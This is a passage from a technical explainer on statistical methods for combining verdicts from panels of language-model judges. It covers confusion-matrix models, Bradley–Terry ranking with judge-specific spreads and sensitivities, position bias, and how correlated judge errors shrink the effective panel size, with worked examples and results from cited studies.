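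Their software can also average over many plausible sets of error rates instead of using only the most likely set. On the anaesthetists' data, both approaches gave broadly the same results, but using only the most likely set gave probabilities closer to 0 and 1. This difference matters if the evaluator plans to use the probabilities as well as the verdicts.

With a hierarchical prior, the model estimates the error rates of a typical judge from the whole panel. It then moves each judge's estimated error rates towards the typical ones, most strongly for judges with few verdicts. This helps when some judges have graded only part of the data. It can make the estimates worse when one judge really is unlike the others, such as a single frontier model in a panel of small ones.

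### Fewer parameters per judge

Another way to handle limited data is to simplify the confusion matrix. In the one-parameter version, often called the one-coin model, each judge has a single accuracy, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. In the class-conditional version, each judge has a separate accuracy for each true class, but its errors are still spread evenly.

MACE, a model developed for crowd workers who click without reading, assumes that a judge knows the true class and returns it with probability θ. Otherwise the judge guesses, drawing a verdict from its own fixed distribution regardless of the item. Suppose a judge has θ = 0.7 and passes 80% of answers when it guesses. It passes correct answers with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 and incorrect ones with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. MACE naturally describes a language model that falls back on one verdict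 when it is unsure, such as choosing whichever response comes first. With two classes, MACE can represent any judge that is better than chance, so it differs from the full model only when there are three or more classes.

GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. A judge with ability α is right about an item with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where β is positive and larger for easier items. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5 and 60% of the time when β is 0.2. The log-odds weight of a vote is αβ, so an item's difficulty changes every judge's weight by the same factor. When the classes are equally common, this affects how confident the panel is but not which class wins, except through the estimates of the judges' abilities. Those estimates benefit because a judge loses less credit for an error on a difficult item.

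GLAD can't represent an item that good judges usually get wrong. As an item gets harder (β approaches zero), the accuracy of a judge with positive ability falls toward one half but never below it. GLAD therefore treats a persuasive wrong answer that most of the panel passes as an easy correct one. It also has to estimate each item's difficulty from only a handful of votes.

| Model | Parameters per judge, 2 classes | Parameters per judge, 5 classes | What it can't represent |
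|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 2 | 20 | items of unequal difficulty |
| Class-conditional | 2 | 5 | confusing neighbouring grades more than distant ones |
| MACE | 2 | 5 | wrong verdicts that depend on the true class |
| One-coin | 1 | 1 | leniency and strictness |
| GLAD | 1, plus 1 per item | 1, plus 1 per item | items that mislead good judges |

The full model can predict better than a simpler one even with little data. Pullin and colleagues compared the full and class-conditional models by how well they predicted the ratings of patients left out of the fitting. The full model's total log-likelihood was higher by 11.7, with a standard error of 3.2, although the paper's text describes the simpler model as slightly preferred. The anaesthetists mostly erred by one grade, which the class-conditional model can't capture because it spreads errors evenly across the wrong grades. Judges that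 score on a scale are likely to err in the same way. For pass or fail verdicts, the choice is mainly between one and two parameters per judge, and two are worth using if some judges are lenient and there are a few hundred items.

### Using the content of the item

All of these models see only the verdicts, so two items with the same votes from the same judges get the same result (GLAD included, since it estimates difficulty from the votes). Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, also use the text of the item. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the item and outputs a probability s that the answer is correct. Each judge has two estimated skills, its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Together these predict the judge's verdict:

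P(pass) = s × P(pass | correct) + (1 − s) × P(pass | incorrect)

Without using reference labels, training adjusts GPT-2 and the skills until the predictions match the judges' actual outputs as closely as possible. To combine the verdicts, the method applies Bayes' rule to the votes, starting from the odds s/(1 − s) instead of the overall class frequencies. Training also penalises large differences between a judge's pass rates on correct and incorrect answers, because a judge with overconfident probabilities would otherwise get too much weight. In a variant called SkillAggregation-X, the skills depend on the text, so a judge can have more influence on some topics than on others.

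Sun and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. In HaluEval-Dialogue, the judges decided whether each of 20,000 replies contained made-up information. In TruthfulQA, they graded 5,918 answers as truthful or not. In Chatbot Arena, they predicted which of two responses a user had preferred in 34,297 conversations. One panel had up to ten judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and another had five judges with roughly 70 billion each. All of these models are far less capable than current ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the figure for the panel of smaller models first and the figure for the panel of larger models second.

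| Rule | HaluEval-Dialogue | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2 / 80.8 | 67.5 / 83.6 | 63.9 / 70.6 |
| Averaged probabilities | 76.3 / 81.1 | 68.1 / 83.9 | 63.2 / 70.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8 / 80.9 | 67.8 / 84.1 | 64.7 / 70.6 |
| Crowdlayer | 79.3 / 83.9 | 67.7 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 70.4 |
| SkillAggregation-X | 81.1 / 84.8 | 68.8 / 84.6 | 64.4 / 70.7 |
| Best single judge | 76.6 / 80.2 | 69.8 / 83.9 | 64.7 / 70.8 |

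Crowdlayer, an older method designed for image classification, also learns from the content but doesn't use the judges' votes in its final prediction. SkillAggregation-X had the highest accuracy of the five aggregation rules in every comparison except Chatbot Arena with small judges, where Dawid–Skene did best. The gains outside HaluEval-Dialogue were small. On TruthfulQA with small judges, for example, Dawid–Skene's lead over a majority vote was 22 answers out of 5,918. SkillAggregation-X beat the best single judge in only three of the six comparisons, though an evaluator without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

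Much of the improvement on HaluEval-Dialogue came from GPT-2. When trained only to imitate the small panel's majority votes, it was right 78.8% of the time, 2.6 points more than the votes themselves. The same training did slightly worse than majority voting on the other two tasks. Reading the item therefore seems to help most when a small model can learn the difference between good and bad answers from noisy labels. But if all the judges favour long answers, GPT-2 could learn to predict their verdicts from length and treat length as correctness.

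The method needs many items. With 1,000 items from TruthfulQA or Chatbot Arena, it didn't reliably beat majority voting. It also uses some labels. Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled items to choose the strength of the penalty and when to stop training, and a small number to remove judges that performed near or below chance. They could have used the same labels to estimate log-odds weights, but the paper doesn't compare the method with that approach.

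Some of the small judges on Chatbot Arena consistently favoured the first response. When the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results, the accuracy of a plain majority vote rose from 63.9% to 66.3%, higher than any aggregation rule had achieved with the original verdicts. Dawid–Skene's lead over majority voting shrank from 0.8 points to 0.1, which suggests that much of its earlier advantage came from correcting this bias. SkillAggregation-X still beat majority voting by 0.6 points. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements the panel must make, whereas fitting a Dawid–Skene model to existing verdicts takes very little computation.

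## Pooling pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model

Sometimes the evaluator needs a ranking, for example of nine chatbots or 16 summaries of one article, rather than a verdict on each item. The judges compare the options two at a time, and the evaluator records which option won each comparison. If every pair has been compared equally often, the evaluator can rank the options by counting wins. Otherwise, an option can get a high win rate just because it was compared with weak ones.

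The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by estimating the strengths of all the options together. Ernst Zermelo published the idea for tournaments in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) mentions Chatbot Arena among several modern users of the model.

### Strengths and win probabilities

Each option i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that it beats option j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

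P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The difference in strength is therefore the log-odds of winning. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change these odds, so the evaluator has to fix one strength or require that the strengths sum to zero.

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 7 of 10. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C, so A's score is ln 4 = 1.39 above B's, and B's is ln(7/3) = 0.85 above C's. A's score is then 2.23 above C's, and the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.90, although no judge has compared the two.

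With more data, the results usually contradict each other a little, and the evaluator looks for the strengths that make them most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the likelihood is

L = Π P(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ

where the product runs over every ordered pair. At its maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A program can start with equal strengths, raise those of options that won more often than predicted, lower the others, and repeat until the numbers match.

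Suppose A and C now meet 10 times and A wins only 6. A then has 14 wins in total, B has 9 and C has 7. The fitted probabilities are 0.67 for A over B, 0.57 for B over C and 0.73 for A over C. These match all three totals (A's is 6.7 + 7.3 = 14) but none of the head-to-head results. Because the model ranks B above C, A's fitted lead over C has to be larger than its lead over B.

When all pairs meet equally often, as here, the model ranks the options in the same order as a simple count of wins and adds only the size of the gaps in strength between them. It can change the order only when some options have faced harder opponents than others.

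### What the data must contain

The comparisons have to link all the options. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the data give no way to compare A with C. Even when all the options are linked, an option that has won every comparison has no finite best estimate of its strength, because raising the estimate always makes the data more probable.

The same thing can happen to a group of options. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four options. A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D, but the only results between the two pairs are wins for A over C and for B over D. The likelihood keeps growing as the scores of A and B rise together relative to those of C and D. A finite solution requires a chain of wins from every option to every other.

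Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a virtual option that has one win and one loss against each real option. If A has beaten B five times out of five, the ordinary estimate of A's chance of beating B is 1. With the virtual option at full weight, it is about 0.90. The virtual option works like the imaginary verdicts that keep log-odds weights finite.

The data don't have to include every pair, which helps because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. Comparing 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 verdicts from each judge for each article. Chen and colleagues also developed a method that chooses the next pair and the next annotator together, favouring uncertain pairs and annotators worth learning about. With human annotators, it reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labelling cost.

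### Cycles and ties

A single list of strengths can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the winner of each pair wins all 10 comparisons, every option has 10 wins and 10 losses. The fitted strengths are then equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of winning for each option in all three pairs, even though the same option won every comparison within a pair.

One judge can produce cycles by judging inconsistently, for instance by attending to accuracy in one comparison and style in the next. A panel can produce them even when every judge is consistent. If three judges rank the options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

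The basic model has no place for ties either. An extension can add a parameter for how often they occur, but the common shortcut is to count a tie as half a win for each side. This treats six wins and four ties the same as eight wins and two losses, even though the first record has no losses. The shortcut seems to do little harm in practice. When *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* removed the ties and refitted its model, the rankings stayed the same on three public datasets. On a fourth, with 45 systems, two pairs swapped places.

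### Position bias

Before fitting any model, the evaluator should deal with judges that favour whichever response comes first (or second). The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the two answers:

p = ½ × [P(X is better, X shown first) + 1 − P(Y is better, Y shown first)]

Suppose a judge would prefer X with probability 0.73 if it had no position bias, but appearing first adds 1.5 to a response's log-odds. The judge prefers X with probability 0.92 when X comes first, and Y with probability 0.62 when Y comes first. X's average over the two orders is (0.92 + 0.38)/2 = 0.65, so the order no longer decides the winner. The bias still makes the verdicts less informative, since 0.65 is closer to one half than 0.73. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.73 exactly if the bias is constant on that scale.

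If the judge sees each pair in both orders and returns only a vote, two votes for the same response count as a win for it, and a vote that changes with the order counts as a tie. An evaluator who can collect only one verdict per pair should choose the order at random, so that position bias adds noise but doesn't consistently help one system.

Skipping this step can cost more than a poor choice of aggregation rule, as it did in Sun and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test.

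### Fitting to wins or to probabilities

When a judge gives probabilities, the evaluator can fit the model by counting each one as a full win for the preferred option, or by splitting the win, so that a probability of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a win for one side and three tenths for the other. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods hard and soft Bradley–Terry, respectively.

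If a judge's probabilities fit the model perfectly, using the probabilities gives the same ranking as counting wins. This holds even if the judge is overconfident, because doubling all its log-odds only doubles the gaps between strengths. Real judges contradict themselves, so when the probabilities are used, a few extreme and mistaken ones can outweigh many mild ones. Counting wins limits each comparison to one vote, but ignores how confident the judge was.

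Qian and colleagues tried both versions with eight small open-weight judges of about 3 to 9 billion parameters each. They used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and measured the average rank correlation with human scores. Fitting to wins gave a higher correlation for five of the eight judges, and for a sixth by a negligible margin. With all eight pooled, fitting to probabilities did better, at 0.494 against 0.473. They explain that the judges' individual inconsistencies partly cancel in a panel.

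Putting every judge's probabilities into one fit sounds like a richer method than averaging them first, but it is the same thing. Let q be the model's probability that i beats j, and let p₁ to p_K be the K judges' probabilities. Together, the judges contribute this to the log-likelihood:

Σₖ [pₖ ln q + (1 − pₖ) ln(1 − q)] = K × [p̄ ln q + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − q)]

where p̄ is the average of the judges' probabilities. The individual values disappear, so judges at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have the same effect as three judges at 0.7. Pooling therefore gives equal weight to a careful judge and a careless one. If some judges skip a pair, the average covers the remaining judges and the pair counts for less.

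### Judges with different spreads

Qian and colleagues propose BT-σ, which gives each judge k its own spread σₖ:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

When two options differ in strength by 1, a judge with a spread of 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with a spread of 2 prefers it with probability 0.62. The program estimates the strengths and spreads together, without labels. A judge gets a small spread if its preferences follow the common ranking closely and firmly, and a large one if they are erratic or always near one half. Multiplying all the strengths and spreads by the same number doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so only the ratios between spreads matter.

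When every judge has compared every pair, the fitted ranking orders the options by a weighted average of the judges' win rates, in which each judge's weight is 1/σₖ. The judge with a spread of 0.5 therefore has four times the weight of the one with a spread of 2. Unlike log-odds weights from a labelled sample, these weights come from how well each judge fits the panel's common ranking.

Crowd-BT, the older method that Chen and colleagues developed for human annotators, models reliability differently. It assumes that an annotator reports the preference predicted by the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and the reverse with probability 1 − η:

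P(judge k prefers i to j) = ηₖ × P(i beats j) + (1 − ηₖ) × P(j beats i)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary model. One with η = 0.5 answers at random, and its comparisons don't affect the fit. One with η = 0 always answers the wrong way round, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and the model reverses its answers. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out that even an annotator with η = 1 isn't always right, because the ordinary model allows mistakes between options of similar strength.

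The table shows how the probability of preferring the better option changes with the gap.

| Gap in strength | Ordinary model | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | BT-σ, spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A Crowd-BT annotator gets 10% of even the easiest comparisons wrong, an error pattern that fits people who sometimes click without reading. A BT-σ judge gets the obvious comparisons right but struggles with close ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* argues that this pattern fits language models better, because they rarely answer at random or maliciously but differ in how well they detect small differences in quality. Crowd-BT would still suit a judge that misreads the output format and reports the wrong letter.

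### How well BT-σ works

Qian and colleagues tested the methods with the same eight judges on SummEval and Topical-Chat, which has 60 conversations with six candidate replies each. The last row of the table shows results for the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, using whichever of the two ordinary fits worked better for it.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
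| Bradley–Terry, fitted to wins | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.4 | not tested |
| Bradley–Terry, fitted to probabilities | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| BT-σ, fitted to probabilities | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| BT-σ, fitted to wins | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| Best single judge | 50.4 | 63.7 |

BT-σ improved on the ordinary fit to probabilities by 1.1 points on SummEval, mostly through better rankings of coherence. On Topical-Chat, it did better on three of the four human-rated qualities but slightly worse on coherence. On both datasets, it also did a little better than adjusting each judge's confidence with human labels, even though Qian and colleagues fitted those adjustments to the test data.

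The four-point gap on SummEval between averaged probabilities and the ordinary fit probably arises because the two methods used different probabilities. The judges compared every pair, so the same probabilities should have produced identical rankings. The paper applies order averaging to all the Bradley–Terry methods, but its formula for the simple average uses the probabilities from only one order. The gap would then show the benefit of asking in both orders, not of the Bradley–Terry model. This also weakens the paper's significance tests, which compare the new methods with the simple average but not with the ordinary fit.

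BT-σ did less well against Gemma, matching it on SummEval and trailing it by almost four points on Topical-Chat. When no labels are available, the fitted spreads give some indication of which judge is best. Across the eight judges, 1/σₖ correlated with the judge's own performance at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat.

The choice of judges mattered more than the choice between BT-σ and the ordinary fit. When Qian and colleagues removed one judge on Topical-Chat, BT-σ fell from 59.9 to 55.1. A panel of three, using the version fitted to wins, reached 63.5, more than the full panel of eight. They tried only one selection of judges for each panel size, so this doesn't show that three judges are better than eight in general.

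### What the spread measures

The main version of BT-σ needs the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible answers, which many commercial models don't provide. The version fitted to wins needs only the judges' votes. It did better than the main version on Topical-Chat, where the judges were less consistent, and worse on SummEval.

The other limit, which is harder to avoid, is that the method rewards consistency, and a biased judge can be very consistent. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle. If most of the panel shares that preference, a judge that ignores length will look unreliable, and the bias may persist in the ranking, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

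In their own results, the spread closely follows consistency. The correlation between 1/σₖ and a judge's freedom from cycles was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat, well above the correlations with performance. Position bias may have caused some of those cycles. For engagingness, one of the qualities rated in Topical-Chat, an average of 44% of all triples of replies formed cycles. But if each pair of six replies has one winner, at most 8 of the 20 triples (40%) can form a cycle. The count therefore probably used verdicts from before the order averaging, when both replies in a pair could win by coming first.

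BT-σ can also treat confidence as skill. Suppose two judges pick the same winner in every comparison, but one judge's log-odds are always half the other's, so it gives a probability of 0.75 when the other gives 0.90. BT-σ assigns the more confident judge half the spread and so twice the weight, although its probabilities contain no extra information.

### Confidence intervals

A ranking should show which of its gaps could be due to chance. In the opening example, the predicted 0.90 for A over C is based on only 20 comparisons. The standard error of A's lead is about 1.05, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 4.29, which corresponds to win probabilities from 0.54 to 0.99.

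*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, released in January 2026, supplies such intervals for a model almost identical to BT-σ. This model multiplies the gap in strength by a sensitivity γₖ for each judge, which is the same as dividing by a spread of 1/γₖ. The paper proves that the comparisons determine the strengths and sensitivities up to a shift and a change of scale, provided that at least two systems differ in strength. To get a unique solution, it makes the strengths sum to zero and the logarithms of the sensitivities sum to zero. It also requires every sensitivity to be positive, because otherwise reversing the ranking and the sign of every sensitivity would fit the data equally well, which is the same mirror-image problem as in the Dawid–Skene model.

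In simulations with 10 to 100 systems and 5 to 20 judges, the model's 95% intervals contained the true strength about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals did so less often, and got worse with more data because they shrank around the wrong values. The ordinary model can still rank the systems correctly in this setting, because the simulations assigned judges to pairs at random and every judge leaned towards the stronger system, which would therefore collect more wins in a large sample. However, it misestimates the size of the gaps between systems.

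The ordinary model can rank systems in the wrong order when different judges see different pairs. Suppose A is 2 points stronger than C, and B is 1 point stronger than C. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.4 makes all the comparisons between A and C, A's apparent lead over C is only 0.8. If a judge with a sensitivity of 1 makes all the comparisons between B and C, B's apparent lead over C is 1, so the model ranks B above A. Estimating each judge's sensitivity corrects this, but only if the two judges have compared enough of the same systems.

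The paper also tested the model on real comparisons from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback and a new dataset with 45 systems, 18 judges and about 36,000 comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, which the paper presents as a correction. However, the data don't show whether GPT-4 was better than Claude v1, in second place, because their strengths were 0.728 and 0.725, with intervals more than 0.4 wide.

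The paper reports that the judge-aware model's intervals were also narrower, averaging 0.264 wide on Chatbot Arena compared with 0.278 for the ordinary model. But the two models put the systems on different scales. The strengths ranged over 1.31 points in the judge-aware model and 1.93 in the ordinary one, so the judge-aware intervals were wider relative to the differences between systems.

In another test, six weak judges and two strong ones compared systems from the new dataset. Estimating sensitivities raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference ranking came from fitting the model with sensitivities to the full data, which gives that model an advantage over the ordinary one. The fitted sensitivities are still informative, ranging from 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. When two systems are half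 a point apart, the first judge would pick the better one 85% of the time and the second 51%.

When the total number of comparisons was small, spreading them across more judges lowered the rank correlation, because each judge made too few for the model to estimate that judge's sensitivity well.

All these intervals measure uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons by the judges in the data. They don't show how a different panel would rank the systems, and they are too narrow if judges tend to make the same mistakes.

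### When judges want different things

Spreads and sensitivities describe how well a judge follows a common ranking, so they can't describe a judge whose ranking differs for good reason. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers to a coding problem. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert and the other two are general-purpose.

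| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's strengths | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Each general judge's strengths | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Panel average | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Expert's departure from the average | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The expert prefers A to B with probability 0.62 and each general judge with probability 0.15. Their average is 0.306, so the ordinary model ranks B, the broken answer, first, and more comparisons only narrow the interval around that result. Estimating each judge's sensitivity doesn't help, because all three respond equally strongly to the panel's average ranking. If the judges compare every pair equally often, experts would have to make up about 78% of the panel for A to come first.

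The model that Yu and colleagues propose, called HJA and released in May 2026, adds a term for real disagreement:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γₖ(μᵢ − μⱼ) + (dₖᵢ − dₖⱼ)

Here μ is the consensus strength of each option, γₖ is judge k's sensitivity to the consensus, and dₖ is judge k's departure from it. To limit the number of parameters, the model builds each departure from a few patterns that the judges share to different degrees, such as a preference for correct code over polish.

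Without further conditions, many combinations of consensus and disagreement would fit the data equally well. HJA defines the consensus as the average of the option strengths estimated for each judge, and makes the sensitivities average 1. The judges' departures from the consensus must sum to zero across judges and be uncorrelated with the consensus. Yu and colleagues prove that these conditions, with some technical ones, leave only one solution apart from arbitrary signs. In the main version, each judge's comparisons must link all the options, so every judge needs more data than for BT-σ. Averaging the strengths also gives more influence to a judge with larger gaps between options, much as a judge that uses a wider range of scores has more influence on a mean.

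HJA gives confidence intervals for the consensus and for each judge's own ranking and sensitivity. In the coding example, B still ranks first in the consensus, but the results also show that the expert disagrees. They don't establish who is right, so someone has to know that the dissenting judge is the expert.

In one simulation, six judges were reliable only on maths and three only on coding, and the models had no data on which comparisons belonged to which subject. HJA recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, a model with sensitivities alone did so in 35, and the ordinary model did so in none.

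Yu and colleagues also used the four datasets from the January paper to test how well the models predicted comparisons left out of the fitting:

| Dataset | HJA | Sensitivities only | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| 45 systems | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Sensitivities hardly improved the predictions. A positive sensitivity changes how strongly a judge prefers the stronger option but not which option the judge prefers, so it affects these figures only by changing the ranking. HJA's advantage suggests that much of the disagreement on the three public datasets was systematic. But these figures measure how well a model predicts verdicts, and predicting a judge's bias correctly doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of the systems.

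Adding sensitivities sometimes made the ranking less stable. When Yu and colleagues added a low level of noisy judging to MT-Bench, the ordinary model scored 0.92 for keeping its original ranking, the model with sensitivities scored 0.67, and HJA scored 1.00.

None of the models was robust to a large biased source. Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured a fixed group of systems and supplied about as many comparisons as the rest of the panel combined. The rank correlation between HJA's rankings before and after this addition was 0.62 on UltraFeedback, but only 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and 0.23 on MT-Bench. On the dataset with 45 systems, it was −0.33, about the same as for the other two models.

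A judge with high sensitivity in HJA is not necessarily reliable, so evaluators should also check how far it departs from the consensus. On Chatbot Arena, HJA gave GLM-4.5-Air an unusually high sensitivity but also an unusually large departure from the consensus. On the 45-system dataset in the January paper, the same judge had a sensitivity near zero, and the paper left it out of the final intervals.

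Forcing one ranking on judges with different tastes loses information that a user may need. Suppose six of ten judges nearly always prefer concise answers and the other four nearly always prefer detailed ones. The pooled model estimates that a system giving concise answers beats one giving detailed answers about 60% of the time. That looks like a slight lead between similar systems, even though every judge has a strong preference. If four judges preferred concise answers and six preferred detailed ones, the ranking would reverse. An evaluator who finds such a split can publish a separate ranking for each group of judges, or ask the judges about concision and detail separately. If one overall ranking is unavoidable, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each taste. Otherwise, the weights depend on how many judges with each taste are on the panel.

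## When judges make the same mistakes

Adding judges to a panel helps only if they err on different items. The correlation between two judges' errors measures how much they tend to err on the same items. The effective number of judges, calculated from the panel's average correlation, is the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information as the panel does.

### Error correlation and the effective number of judges

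Suppose two judges have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the items. The correlation between their errors is

r = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If the errors are independent, b equals e₁e₂ and r is zero. Two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would then both be wrong on 9% of items. If they are both wrong on 17%, r is 0.38.

To get the effective number, count each wrong verdict as 1 and each right one as 0, and average over the panel. With K independent judges, this average has variance σ²/K. If every pair of judges has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (K − 1)r times as large, the same as for a panel of

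K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 therefore count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As K grows, the formula approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so no number of such judges would count as more than 2.6.

The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. In the earlier example of shared leniency, a fifth of incorrect answers fooled each of nine judges 80% of the time. The correlation on incorrect answers was 0.43, the effective number was 2.0, and the majority passed 20% of all incorrect answers. Suppose instead that the nine judges return identical verdicts on a random 43% of incorrect answers and err independently on the rest. If each judge still passes 24% of incorrect answers, the correlation and the effective number are the same as before, but the majority passes only 13%.

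A positive correlation between judges' errors also doesn't prove that conditional independence fails. Suppose lenient judges each pass 40% of incorrect answers and fail 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent within each class. If half the answers are correct, any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.18 over all items, because every judge errs more often on incorrect answers. An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

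### Nine judges that count as two

Kohli measured this on nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses fits a story better. For these three datasets, the reference label is the most common answer among 100 annotators. In RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

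Kohli simulated an independent version of the panel to find out what it would achieve without shared errors. The simulation sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and estimated a confusion matrix for every judge in every group. It then drew each judge's vote on each item at random from the matching matrix, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones in each group, but within a group they err independently.

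The table shows accuracy in percent. The "correlation-adjusted" row uses weights that minimise the variance of the panel's average error, so judges whose errors resemble the others' get less weight.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
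| Correlation-adjusted | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Independent prediction | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the real panel is 22 points less accurate than the simulated one, and no rule recovers as much as half a point of that loss. On the other three datasets, the best single judge beats every rule, although an evaluator needs labels to identify that judge.

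The accuracy-weighted row is a poor test of how much labels can help. The judges' accuracies on MNLI run from 64% to 72%, so the five weakest judges together outweigh the four strongest. Weights this similar could only break the 11 ties. Kohli didn't test log-odds weights, which would hardly have differed on MNLI but might have helped on RewardBench, where one judge was clearly better than the majority vote.

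Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, the average correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

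Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy dropped to 69.2%.

### Are the shared errors really errors?

The reference labels in the sentence datasets are majority opinions, and people often disagree about the items. If 55 annotators choose one reading and 45 another, nine competent judges may all choose the second and all be marked wrong. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed about most. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

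Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was 2.67, higher than for the full set but still far below nine. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and got an effective number of 5.79 on MNLI, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. Because the draws were independent, this correlation reflects only how much the items vary in difficulty and ambiguity. It doesn't measure whether human annotators share biases, so it isn't good evidence that people are more independent than models.

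RewardBench is a better check because its labels are much less disputed, and the effective number there was even lower. But all nine judges leaned towards the response shown first, and Kohli showed each pair in only one randomly chosen order. Some of the shared errors would probably disappear if the judges saw both orders. Position can't matter in the sentence datasets, so neither disputed labels nor position bias explains the results on all four.

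The 22-point shortfall on MNLI is probably too large, since disputed labels inflate it. Using three difficulty groups also leaves out much of the variation between items. With ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap, up from 6.8%. The 6.8-point shortfall on RewardBench is more believable. It is still serious, because the error rate was 7.3%, compared with the 0.5% expected from independent judges.

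### Evidence from other models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models, though mostly answering multiple-choice questions rather than judging. They measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

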